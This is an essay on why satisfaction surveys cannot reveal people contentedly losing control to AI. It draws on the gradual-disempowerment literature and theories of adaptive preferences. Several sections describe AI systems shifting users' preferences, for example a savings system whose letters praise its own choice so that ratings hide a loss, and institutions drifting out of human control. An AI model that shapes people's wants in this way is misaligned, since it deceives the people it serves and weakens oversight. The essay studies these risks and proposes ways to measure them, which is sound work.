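# Why satisfaction-based monitoring cannot detect contented human disempowerment

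## What is contented disempowerment, and why might a survey miss it?

Contented disempowerment is the condition of people who have lost power over their lives or their society and sincerely accept or welcome the loss. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in it because AI systems could take over work, decisions and whole institutions in small, convenient steps, with the people giving up control pleased at each one. Governments and companies learn how people are doing largely by asking them. People who are pleased will give favorable answers, and it is unclear how much those answers prove.

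*Disempowerment* is the loss of the ability to command resources, influence outcomes or reverse decisions that matter to one's life or society. On a small scale, a borrower is disempowered when a bank's program turns down a loan and the bank has closed the office where somebody could overrule the program. This definition stays close to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite condition, control, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It adds that control comes in levels and always belongs to somebody in particular. A person can lose control over the route to work while keeping control over where to work, and the bank's directors may have gained some control where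 the borrower lost it.

*Contentment* means sincere acceptance, as when a driver who has followed a satnav for ten years can no longer cross town without it and is glad to be rid of the chore. *Satisfaction-based monitoring* means judging how people fare by their own evaluations in wellbeing surveys, approval polls, product ratings and complaints. The navigation app does this on a small scale when it prompts the driver to rate the trip. A five-star rating is probably an honest and accurate verdict on the route, but it does not measure whether the driver could have found the way alone.

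Not every such arrangement is a loss of power. Handing over a decision while keeping the ability to judge the result and take the decision back is *delegation*, which is common in ordinary life. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future while surviving and prospering. But they argue that delegation alone does not establish such a loss, since people may keep their decision rights and the option of replacing the system. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, also hold that deferring to an AI is not in itself a problem.

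For individuals, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose a test. They speak of "preference inversion" only when a person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided, and discounts or denies the loss. Someone who has lost the skill but knows exactly what she traded away is, on their account, delegating rationally. The satnav driver may be just such a person. She has still lost an ability, so she falls under contented disempowerment in a very minor way, and the term carries no accusation that she is confused. (Preference inversion is itself a prediction of a theoretical paper, and its authors say that the model still needs empirical validation.)

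At the other extreme, Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a vastly capable AI that relieves people of the fatigue of deciding what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, and turns them into "happy slaves". Krook mostly appeals to recent trends to support the claim that people would accept this, so the passage illustrates the worry better than it supports it. A more careful account has to explain how whole societies could reach that state without anyone intending it.

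### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues offer such an account. They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well on the whole, though imperfectly. One reason is that people control these systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another, which is easier to overlook, is that the systems need people in order to run. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its population healthy, schooled and fairly cooperative, and a firm that depends on skilled staff cannot treat them just as it likes. Nobody has to design or defend this second kind of alignment, because it comes with the need for human labour and thought.

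When AI can do people's labour and thinking more cheaply, institutions no longer need people for either. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the shorter version of the argument, gives the example of a state that draws its revenue from AI profits instead of its citizens' work, and so has little incentive to ensure that they are represented. Elections might continue but give citizens less influence over the state.

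Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system deceives anyone or seizes anything. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches a scenario in which a company's share price plummets when its board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and officials do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. Leaders who resist relying on AI lose ground to their competitors. The loss of human influence also spreads between domains, since companies that gain from replacing people can use their money to shape policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could become effectively irreversible and, in the worst case, end in extinction.

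That is a long chain of events, and 80,000 Hours takes it seriously but says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. The measurement problem depends on only one step in the middle of the chain, which is that human influence can shrink while life goes well.

Kulveit and colleagues call that situation *relative disempowerment*, in which people keep or improve their material standard of living while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because they can't afford resources that an AI-driven economy puts to other uses. The distinction also applies to states and culture. In the relative versions, citizens might get better services from a state they have less and less influence over, or a richer supply of entertainment from a culture that people no longer do much to shape. In the absolute versions, the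 state or the culture harms them.

Surveys detect absolute disempowerment reasonably well, because hungry and frightened people tend to say so. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect. Kulveit and colleagues warn that prosperity could mask the shift, and 80,000 Hours notes that, early in the process, the first leaders to adopt AI experience success. 80,000 Hours adds that some versions of the outcome could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society that benevolent AI systems expertly manage and fundamentally control. Perhaps some of these would be utopias, but a high satisfaction score would also be compatible with much worse outcomes.

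### The argument

The reasoning behind the worry about surveys goes as follows.

1. Satisfaction-based instruments record people's evaluations of their lives, services or products.
2. Those evaluations depend partly on what people expect.
3. Expectations about control can fall along with control.
4. Therefore the same reading can come from a society that kept control and from one that lost it.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines subjective wellbeing in its measurement guidelines as good mental states, including how people evaluate their lives and react emotionally to their experiences. It recommends a scale from 0 to 10 for most questions, and by 2023 close to 90% of its members were collecting data on life satisfaction in national household surveys. The guidelines also cover whether people feel autonomous, but that feeling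 is also self-reported. The OECD offers these figures as a complement to objective measures, but the argument applies to anyone who treats them as sufficient.

Research on public services supports premise 2. The standard theory holds that citizens compare a service with what they expected and are satisfied when it matches or exceeds that expectation. In *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services*, Van Ryzin (2004) surveyed New Yorkers and found that expectations, and especially the gap between expectations and performance, help determine satisfaction with city services. This theory had become the field's predominant approach by the time Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published their meta-analysis, *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*.

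But expectations do not always affect satisfaction. *Returning home*, a study of how people readapt after returning to their own country, found that life satisfaction was highest among those whose experience had been better than they expected. Once the analysis held experience constant, however, expectations had no separate effect. If control works the same way, so that having it makes people satisfied whatever they had expected, premise 2 fails where the argument needs it, and a survey could detect the loss of control.

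Research on how young people choose occupations offers limited evidence for premise 3. *Aspiration–attainment gaps predict adolescents' subjective well-being* builds on a theory in which adolescents identify a range of acceptable jobs, then narrow it to the opportunities they believe they have. Theories differ on how this narrowing happens and when it is a concern. None of these studies examined control over institutions, so applying findings about jobs, or about the city services of premise 2, to that kind of control requires a further inference.

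Premise 3 does not require expectations to always fall when people's control declines. The argument holds even if they fall only sometimes, because its conclusion is only about what can happen.

### A worked example

A toy model makes the dependence on expectations visible. Let satisfaction be

S = G − 0.5 × max(0, E − C)

where G stands for material outcomes, C for the control people have and E for the control they expect, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The last term is a penalty for disappointment: it takes off half a point for each point by which control falls short of expectation, and nothing when control meets or exceeds it. Suppose that AI raises G from 6 to 7 while C drops from 8 to 2.

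| Case | G | C | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Control lost, expectations unchanged | 7 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Control lost, expectations fall with it | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Control kept, same material gain | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

If people still expect the control they used to have, satisfaction falls from 6 to 4 and the survey detects the loss. If their expectations fall along with their control, satisfaction rises from 6 to 7, the same score as in a society that had the same material gain and lost no control.

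Satisfaction can stay at 6 even if expectations do not fall all the way. If E falls only to 4, the remaining two-point gap lowers satisfaction by one point, and the material gain offsets this. Prosperity and lowered expectations therefore both help mask the loss of control. In absolute disempowerment, there is no material gain. If G falls from 6 to 3, satisfaction falls to 3 even if people have completely stopped expecting control.

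The speed of the loss also matters. Suppose that C falls by one point a year for six years while G rises evenly from 6 to 7, and that expectations trail control by a year. The gap between expectations and control then never exceeds one point. Satisfaction dips to about 5.7 in the first year, returns to 6 by the third and reaches 7 in the seventh. An analyst might dismiss the initial dip of a third of a point as a temporary fluctuation. If the same loss had happened all at once, before anyone had adjusted, satisfaction would have fallen to 4.

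The model is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its weight of 0.5 for control. Its general form has a precedent in *Internet, unmet aspirations and the U-shape of life*, where life satisfaction equals the sum of satisfactions from different areas of life minus a weighted total of past disappointments. Those disappointments concern life satisfaction itself, and unlike the toy model, the equation also counts pleasant surprises in a person's favour.

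The toy model also assumes that control affects satisfaction only through disappointment, and the finding from *Returning home* bears on this assumption. If control also contributes directly, through an added term b × C, then the change in satisfaction once expectations have fully adjusted is 1 − 6b, and measured satisfaction falls whenever b is greater than one-sixth. A fairly small direct effect would therefore reveal the loss of control in this example, though a larger material gain would mask it again. Whether wellbeing data contain such an effect, and how large it is, are empirical questions.

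### What "cannot detect" means

The claim that satisfaction-based monitoring cannot detect contented disempowerment means that satisfaction data alone cannot distinguish the third row of the table from the fourth. Better sampling would not help. Suppose an analyst knows the formula and has an exact figure for G from other statistics. If S = 7 and G = 7, she can work out that the penalty is zero, so people have at least as much control as they expect, but she cannot work out how much control that is. An independent measure of C would distinguish the two rows, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human and AI influence directly.

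Some losses of control do make people less satisfied, as in the second row, and a survey can detect those. Surveys are still useful because, as the OECD points out, they can reveal dissatisfaction and unrest that economic figures do not pick up. A falling score is a reason to look for something wrong, but a steady or rising score is much harder to interpret.

How much reassurance a good score should give depends on how often people who lose control stop expecting it. Take an analyst who thinks a society is equally likely to have kept or lost control, and who assumes that a society which kept it will report high satisfaction. If expectations fall along with control in nine out of ten cases of loss, a high score lowers her probability of loss only from 50% to 47%. If they do so in one case out of ten, the same score lowers it to 9%. The difference comes from her belief about how people respond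 to losing power, which she cannot get from the satisfaction data.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues at length that people would resist disempowerment. Jedlička criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for technological determinism, the view that technology advances and society gives way. According to Jedlička, both scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse and omit those that would counteract them, which reduces the public to onlookers.

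Jedlička then describes the mechanisms he thinks are missing. People act on how they interpret a new technology, sometimes in an organised way. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI in 2023. Psychologists have also described *reactance*, a drive to restore a freedom that a person sees as threatened. Institutions differ too, so the European Union, China and the United States will probably not follow a single path. Jedlička even expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval large enough to redirect its development before it arrives, and he calls this a "social singularity".

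Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of smooth trajectories, but it is weaker against the relative kind of disempowerment. The machine-breakers acted under economic pressure, and in the model's terms their G was falling. Reactance requires people to perceive that they are losing a freedom they value, which means E is still above C. Both mechanisms depend on people feeling a loss, and surveys run into difficulty when people no longer feel one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might not manage to notice and stop the process, because pressure in one domain undermines resistance in another. They also mention the lack of external reference points, which makes it hard to judge how far things have drifted.

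Jedlička concedes that some people may come to find AI companionship normal and prefer it to human relationships, and that some pathways may end in disempowerment. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out, seemingly from nowhere. A satisfaction survey taken during that time might well show calm.

Suppose Jedlička is right and societies split into people who defend the AI order and people who resent it. In the model, the resentful keep E at 8 and score 4, while the contented score 7. If fewer than a third are resentful, average satisfaction still rises above its starting point of 6, even though everyone has lost six points of control. A breakdown by group would show the disagreement, but not that the contented majority had lost anything.

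Jedlička's argument concerns how likely a quiet loss of control is. If it succeeds, contented disempowerment will be rarer and more local than the gradual scenarios imply, and a good satisfaction score deserves more trust. But the reason for that extra trust would be the history and psychology of resistance, and the score still could not be used to tell a society that had kept control from one that had contentedly lost it.

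## How do people come to prefer what they are left with?

The case against satisfaction surveys depends on the claim that people who lose control at least sometimes come to expect less of it. Philosophers and economists have studied how this could happen since the early 1980s, mostly in connection with poverty and the position of women. They call the result an *adaptive preference*, a preference that has changed because a person's options were limited. They disagree about what else the term requires, so a person who happily leaves everything to an AI system has an adaptive preference on some accounts but not on others.

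### The fox and the grapes

The standard account comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster uses the fable against utilitarianism, which he takes to judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he does not want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he will never eat them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by citing his preferences. La Fontaine's version, which Elster prints at the head of his chapter, ends by asking whether the fox did not do better than complain. Someone who monitored the fox only through complaints would conclude that he was content.

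The preference changes "behind the back" of the person, in Elster's phrase. Wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, a process the fox is unaware of removes this discomfort by removing his desire for the grapes, without his deciding to give it up.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum lists several cases that Elster distinguishes from adaptive preference. One is learning, as when someone eats a great many grapes and stops liking them. Changes due to learning tend to last, whereas adaptive preferences are usually reversible, so the same person may prefer the city while living in the city and the country while living in the country. Another is wishful thinking, which changes how people perceive their situation but not what they want. Elster also excludes desires that someone else deliberately induces. This category matters when whoever limits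 people's options can also influence what they want.

The most troublesome contrast is with *character planning*, in which a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately reshapes her desires to fit them. A violinist with a ruined hand might come to feel, without noticing any change, that concert music was always pretentious. Or she might decide to devote herself to teaching and work at loving it. Elster objects only to the unnoticed adaptation. He notes that it tends to make people give up more than their circumstances require and disparage what they can't have. A planner can fit her desires to her options more exactly, usually by valuing what remains more highly.

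### People who expect little

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) imagines a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has taught to be satisfied. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but argues that other things matter too. He points out that a person can say, without contradicting herself, that she still values something but has learnt to be happy without it. A questionnaire about satisfaction therefore does not measure what she values.

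Sen argues that counting fulfilled desires does not solve the problem, because desiring something takes some courage. People with no hope of getting a thing stop wanting it to spare themselves disappointment, though they may still value it just as highly. Sen thinks comparisons of people's desires mislead in a predictable direction, by making the people at the bottom look better off than they are, but he does not conclude that such comparisons are impossible.

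*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) applies this to households where women get less food and medical care than men. A woman who thinks only of her family's welfare and regards the division as legitimate helps to keep it going. Sen warns against treating the absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality. He also thinks such perceptions can change, for instance when women take paid work outside the home or the subject becomes political.

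Nussbaum recounts a survey that Sen uses as evidence, which the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after famine struck Bengal. Widows tended to be a particularly deprived group in health and nutrition, yet only 2.5% of them ranked their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 45.6% of widowers. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen regards as the more subjective of the two answers.

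This is good evidence that self-reports can contradict people's real condition, although the comparison, as Nussbaum gives it, relies on what is known about widows in general and not on examinations of these respondents. It is weaker evidence about why this happens. Sen attributes the gap to quiet acceptance of deprivation, but a widow who thought it unwise to complain to a stranger would have given the same answer as one who had stopped noticing her ailments.

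Nussbaum draws her own cases from conversations with Indian women. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln, where women were paid less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself and left her to support the children. She protested against neither because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, washing more often and keeping flies off their food.

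The women's discontent had risen a great deal, so a satisfaction survey might well have recorded the programme as a failure. Yet they were pleased with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back. Nussbaum offers no before-and-after figures, and she reports the charge that such programmes merely brainwash people. These women had lived both ways and preferred the second, which counts against that charge, though the programme had also influenced the standards by which they judged.

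Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up, these women had never known anything else. Nussbaum, like Sen, counts such lifelong habituation as adaptation. She argues that to recover from it, people must first see that their situation is bad and then see that they have a right to something better. She also thinks Elster condemns too much. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. People adjust to such limits without planning to and are mostly better off for it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that Elster treats adaptation only as a process and includes no objective standard of wellbeing. Nussbaum thinks we need such a standard to distinguish giving up on clean water from giving up on a career in opera.

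### Colburn's repair

Elster holds that adaptive preferences are bad because they undermine autonomy, and that planned preferences do not undermine it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but argues that Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomy as what remains after removing the desires produced by irrational processes, but we cannot use this definition to identify which processes are bad. It is also unclear how planning differs from adaptation, since in both cases a person's wants change because of what she believes she cannot have. Colburn finds three possible answers in Elster's writing and rejects them all.

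The first proposed difference between adaptation and planning is that adaptation is a purely causal process. But a planner's decision to change herself also has causes and effects, so causation doesn't distinguish the two. The second is that adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. Colburn replies that people probably form most of their preferences unconsciously. People don't decide to become hungry at noon or sleepy at midnight, for example, and a plausible view of autonomy wouldn't object to their desire to eat or sleep.

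The third answer is Elster's claim that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer, shape planned ones. This fits Gerald Dworkin's well-known theory that autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's immediate desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. Colburn borrows a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. If the second preference suppresses the first, Elster's account has to classify the result as character planning. Yet higher-order preferences can be adaptive too, and her wish to be obedient may itself be a response to how little her society offers an independent woman.

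Colburn starts afresh by defining a person as autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. To decide for herself, she must be disposed to endorse the value if she reflected on it, though she need not have done so. Her reflection must also be free of influences that take the decision away from her.

He argues that an influence is objectionable when it is *covert*, meaning that the person cannot know it explains her preference, because it would stop being the explanation if she did. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. In the interval, people in the audience want ice cream and think they want it for its own merits. If the manager tells them about the frames, they may still want it, but the frames alone no longer explain why. They either find their own reasons for eating ice cream or disown the desire and experience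 it as a craving.

The fox fits this description, because he cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it only because he cannot reach them. A planner knows from the start why she has her preference, so Colburn can clearly distinguish her from the fox. This also explains why the second answer seemed promising. Covert influences are unconscious, but they have to stay hidden, whereas most unconscious influences only happen to be hidden.

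Colburn concedes that the argument will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently or do not value it. It also seems to leave out some of the people Sen and Nussbaum had in mind. Jayamma knew that her wages were not going to change, and she could perhaps have given that as her reason for not complaining. If so, the explanation was not covert, and by Colburn's test her acceptance was conscious resignation. In Nussbaum's account, she lacked the idea that anyone was wronging her. A person who has given up control to an AI system could resemble either the fox or Jayamma, and telling her the true cause of her contentment would unsettle it only if she resembled the fox.

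### Four histories behind one answer

In a hypothetical case, an AI system manages a retired teacher's savings. Her bank asks her to rate her satisfaction with the arrangement from 0 to 10, and she answers 7.

The teacher may have adapted. She used to enjoy choosing funds, but since the bank stopped offering accounts that customers run themselves, she has come to believe that investing always bored her. She sincerely gives boredom as her reason for preferring to let the bank choose.

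Someone who knows she has lost an option may deliberately make herself content without it. She sees no point in minding for the rest of her life, so she sets out to care less, for example by cancelling her financial newspaper and joining a choir. Afterwards, she can accurately describe what she did and why.

The teacher may resent the system but hide it because her name is on the form and she will need a loan from the same bank in the spring. This is *preference falsification*, which means publicly stating a preference one does not hold, usually from fear or social pressure.

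Or she may have made an informed choice to delegate. The bank still offers self-managed accounts. She compared the costs and results and decided that the system does better than she did. She reads the statements closely enough to notice a problem, and she could take over again next week.

The toy model from the previous section shows how the same answer arises. In that model, satisfaction (S) drops when control (C) falls short of expected control (E). Material outcomes (G) are set to 7 in all four histories.

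| History | C | E | True S | Reported S | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to limits | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | Her interest faded after the option went, and she explains it some other way |
| Character planning | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | She can say that the option went and what she did about it |
| Preference falsification | 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 | She answers differently when the bank cannot see |
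| Informed delegation | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | She can check the system's work and take the money back |

Only the first two cases are contented disempowerment. In the third she has lost control and is unhappy about it, and in the fourth she still has control.

The easiest check is whether she could take the money back and manage it, which depends on the bank's rules and her competence, not her feelings. This separates delegation from the other possibilities. Asking her again in confidence would then help identify falsification. Nussbaum notes that women living under oppression often speak very differently to people they trust, or show what they think in hidden actions.

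Telling adaptation from planning is harder because all the numbers in the model are the same, so an investigator has to find out how the preference came about. Colburn suggests comparing the explanation people give of their own commitments with the one an informed outsider would give. If the teacher planned her contentment, the outsider's explanation will mostly match hers. If she adapted, it will have to include the closure of the accounts, which she leaves out. A record of what she wanted before the closure would help a lot, since her memory of it may have changed along with the preference.

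Elster's point about reversibility suggests an experiment in which the bank brings back self-managed accounts. If the teacher's old interest returns, her preference had probably adapted to the limit. If it does not return, the result is less informative. She may have deliberately learned to be content and grown fond of the choir, or she may have adapted and since lost the skill to manage an account. Habituation of the kind Nussbaum describes might also outlast the limit that produced it.

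An official who only wants to know whether customers have lost power can ignore the distinction between adaptation and planning. The distinction matters more for deciding what to do about the loss, because a planner has already considered her position and would learn nothing from a leaflet about it. But planning is not always benign. Colburn cites David Zimmerman's worry about people who consciously get rid of their own desires because their options have shrunk so drastically.

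One person can also move from one history to another. A teacher who delegated carefully at 65 may have stopped reading the statements by 80, and the bank may have stopped offering self-managed accounts in the meantime, but she could rate her satisfaction 7 throughout.

### When the system can change what people want

In the fable, nobody gained from the fox's change of mind, but sometimes a party that benefits from people's loss of control can also influence what they want. Nussbaum finds an early discussion of this in John Stuart Mill, who argued that men, unlike other masters, wanted women's willing submission as well as their obedience, and used education to get it.

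An AI system could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that interacting with such systems may change people's preferences as a by-product of optimization. Its example is a recommender system that optimizes for immediate enjoyment and so may show people more and more short, highly stimulating content.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines how this affects the first welfare theorem, a standard economic defence of markets. The theorem says that, under certain conditions, once a competitive market has settled, no reallocation can make one person better off without making another worse off. It takes people's preferences as given. Perrier drops that assumption and writes welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is what a person consumes, r is the rights she has over her own choices, and s is the institutional rules on matters such as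 delegation and manipulation. On this view, satisfying a preference that somebody induced in her is not worth the same as satisfying one she formed herself.

In Perrier's model, an AI delegate chooses for a person by maximizing an objective U, which may differ from her welfare W. Perrier derives a limit on the harm that this difference, D = U − W, can do. The delegate's pick scores at least as high on U as the option that is best for her, so it can be worse for her only to the extent that the delegate overrates it, underrates the best option, or both. If D never exceeds some amount in either direction, the loss is at most twice that amount.

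Suppose one portfolio is worth 8 to the teacher and another is worth 6, and the system can misjudge each by up to 1 point. It might score both at 7 and choose the second. She would then lose 2 points, which is the most she could lose from errors of that size.

That calculation holds her values fixed. Now suppose the bank estimates W by asking her, and the system's monthly letters praise the kind of portfolio it has picked. After a year she rates it 8. Her ratings no longer show the loss, which is still 2 points by the values she began with. The bank would have seen the same rise in her ratings if the system had switched to the better portfolio.

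Perrier calls such an influence an *autonomy externality* when it affects people's beliefs or preferences and no price or rule accounts for it. The result shows only that the theorem no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, not that the outcome is inefficient, and the paper does not measure how often AI systems have such effects. Perrier mentions familiar remedies, including liability, audits and regulation.

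*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes a slower problem, in which a delegate pursues a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it. Ruan therefore asks whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can change their ends, and have some part in governing the systems that shape their choices. A person could meet the first three conditions but not the fourth if she no longer thinks to ask whether she wants what she used to want.

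Most of the tests from the savings example fail here. Elster proposed that if someone wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped the want. If the teacher still has access to a self-managed account, this rules out adaptation to limits, but not manipulation, because a system can make an option unattractive while leaving it open. Asking her in confidence or restoring the option would not distinguish her from an informed delegator, because she is sincere and the option was never removed.

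Colburn's test still applies, because it concerns how a preference is explained, whether or not anybody meant to produce it. But the test is strict. If a listener knows that a streaming service gave her a taste for jazz and loves jazz anyway, the influence was not covert. Colburn also allows, in a footnote, that someone who fails at planning her own character might openly decide to let an expert in covert techniques shape it. Such consent would cover an app that the teacher chose in order to worry less about money, but not obviously a savings system that she chose for its returns and that also changed her attitude to risk.

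*Constructive Alignment* proposes to measure a system's influence on people's preferences and limit it. The influence is measured as the difference between the preferences people would be expected to have under the system and those they would have under some baseline arrangement. The proposal caps this difference both at each step and in total over a period, since a slow drift could pass the check at every step. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, the comparison can use people's choices in a fixed situation. The bank might offer the same portfolios every year to customers who use the AI system and to similar customers who use a human adviser, and see whether their choices diverge.

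A widening gap would be evidence of influence, but not of bad influence. The baseline is also disputable, since human advisers steer their clients too, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which an assistant anchors people to their present values and may keep them from experiences that would have helped them grow. In the paper's experiments, stronger anchoring to past preferences made the population worse off.

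### Where comfortable people differ

The classic cases are only a partial guide to people who are doing well and hand over control by choice. Nussbaum could tell that the women in Andhra Pradesh were malnourished, whatever they thought. Someone who leaves her finances, her diary and most of her decisions to AI may be healthy and solvent, and if she has lost anything, it is control. By Nussbaum's reasoning, whether that loss matters depends on whether control is something people need, like clean water, or something they can reasonably stop wanting, like a career in opera. Her list of central capabilities emphasizes choice and practical reason, but it doesn't specify how much choice anyone needs about investment funds.

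The comfortable person also differs from the fox, who never had the grapes, and the village, which had never had clean water, because she had control and gave it up while she could have kept it. By Elster's test of freedom, her preference was therefore not adaptive when she made the choice. It could become adaptive later, if she can no longer regain control and stops caring that she can't.

The deprived people Sen describes want less so that they can avoid disappointment, whereas someone who hands over a chore mostly feels relief. Nussbaum adds that privileged people get used to care and pampering, and may be unusually discontented when they lose the person who provided it. People who rely on AI might similarly become more demanding about service and less demanding about control. Their satisfaction ratings would then fall sharply during an outage but hardly change if a bank abolished its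 appeals procedure.

The Bengal survey was informative partly because there were widowers to compare with the widows. If a whole society hands over the same decisions at about the same time, there may be no comparison group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes what may be a closer parallel, taken from the philosopher Uma Narayan. Sufi Pirzadi women in India live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They acknowledge that this severely limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men, but they value the propriety it signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan holds that a normal adult's choice is autonomous unless she has a serious impairment or somebody literally coerces her. Marina Oshana holds that autonomy requires actual power over the important choices in one's life, so severe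 outside constraints rule it out. Narayan and Oshana would presumably disagree in the same way about a person who can list exactly what she has lost to an AI system, is glad of the arrangement, and can no longer get out of it.

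## Is contentment ever enough to show that nothing is wrong?

When someone has lost control over an important part of her life and is sincerely glad of it, something could still be wrong in two ways. Her life might be going less well than she thinks, or it might be going well while she lacks something else that matters, such as freedom. Whether anyone has the right to contradict her is a separate question, and it may be that nobody does, even if she is mistaken.

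Suppose the retired teacher is 80, and an AI system now manages her savings, pays her bills and plans her weeks. She can no longer do these things herself, and the company that supplies the system gives her no way to overrule it or leave. But she is healthy and solvent and enjoys her days. When the company asks how satisfied she is, she sincerely answers 9 out of 10.

### Is her life going well?

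Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On that view, the teacher is doing well as long as she enjoys herself. A hedonist could still ask whether she would have enjoyed her days more with some control over them, which her answer of 9 does not settle. Robert Nozick raised the best-known objection to hedonism in 1974, when he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in, which suggests they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. LibreTexts notes that adaptive preferences are another common reason for rejecting happiness accounts of wellbeing.

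Desire theorists think a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. In the simplest version, only her actual desires count. The teacher wants the system to run her affairs, and it does. On this view, giving her control back would not benefit her, because she doesn't want it. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, points out the awkward consequence that if all that matters is avoiding frustrated desires, getting rid of a desire is as good as satisfying it, and often easier.

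Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Their verdict on the teacher depends on what she doesn't know. Perhaps she assumes that she could leave the system whenever she liked. She might be horrified to learn that she can't, or she might not mind, and her answer of 9 is compatible with either reaction.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. If autonomy belongs on the list, the teacher is missing something good. She may not be worse off overall, though, because the system may have given her better health and more time with friends.

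The capability view of Sen and Nussbaum concerns what people are really able to do or be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. The teacher is like someone who has no food in the house but isn't hungry. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes control over one's political and material environment, so a capability theorist would count the teacher's position as a loss, though it is unclear how large.

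Sincere contentment is therefore close to decisive only for a hedonist or a simple desire theorist. An official who treats a good survey result as proof that people are doing well has taken a side in this dispute, probably without meaning to.

### Is she free?

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin at first took freedom to be roughly the absence of obstacles to doing what one wants. He later saw that, by this definition, a slave who had learned to want only what his master allowed would count as free, and a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to like their lives. Berlin therefore revised the definition so that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to her, and how many, whether or not she wants to go through them. He allowed that learning to want less may make her happier or safer, but denied that it makes her freer.

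By this definition, the teacher has lost some freedom, however she feels about it. She may also have gained some, if the system has given her the time and money to travel. Berlin admitted that nobody can count exactly the options open to a person, so it may be unclear whether she is less free overall, and a satisfaction score does not help to determine this.

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person can be unfree even when nobody interferes with him. A slave with a kindly master may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master lets him, and the master could change his mind tomorrow. Pettit considers the slave unfree because the master has a power to interfere that the slave cannot check. In a later article, Pettit extends Berlin's argument that a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to like his cell. He reasons that, if Berlin is right, charming the guard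 into leaving the cell unlocked would not free the prisoner either.

Berlin and Pettit would disagree about a company that lets the teacher take her affairs back whenever she likes but could withdraw the option at a week's notice. Berlin would say that the option is open to her, while Pettit would say that she remains at the company's mercy until she has a law or contract she can enforce.

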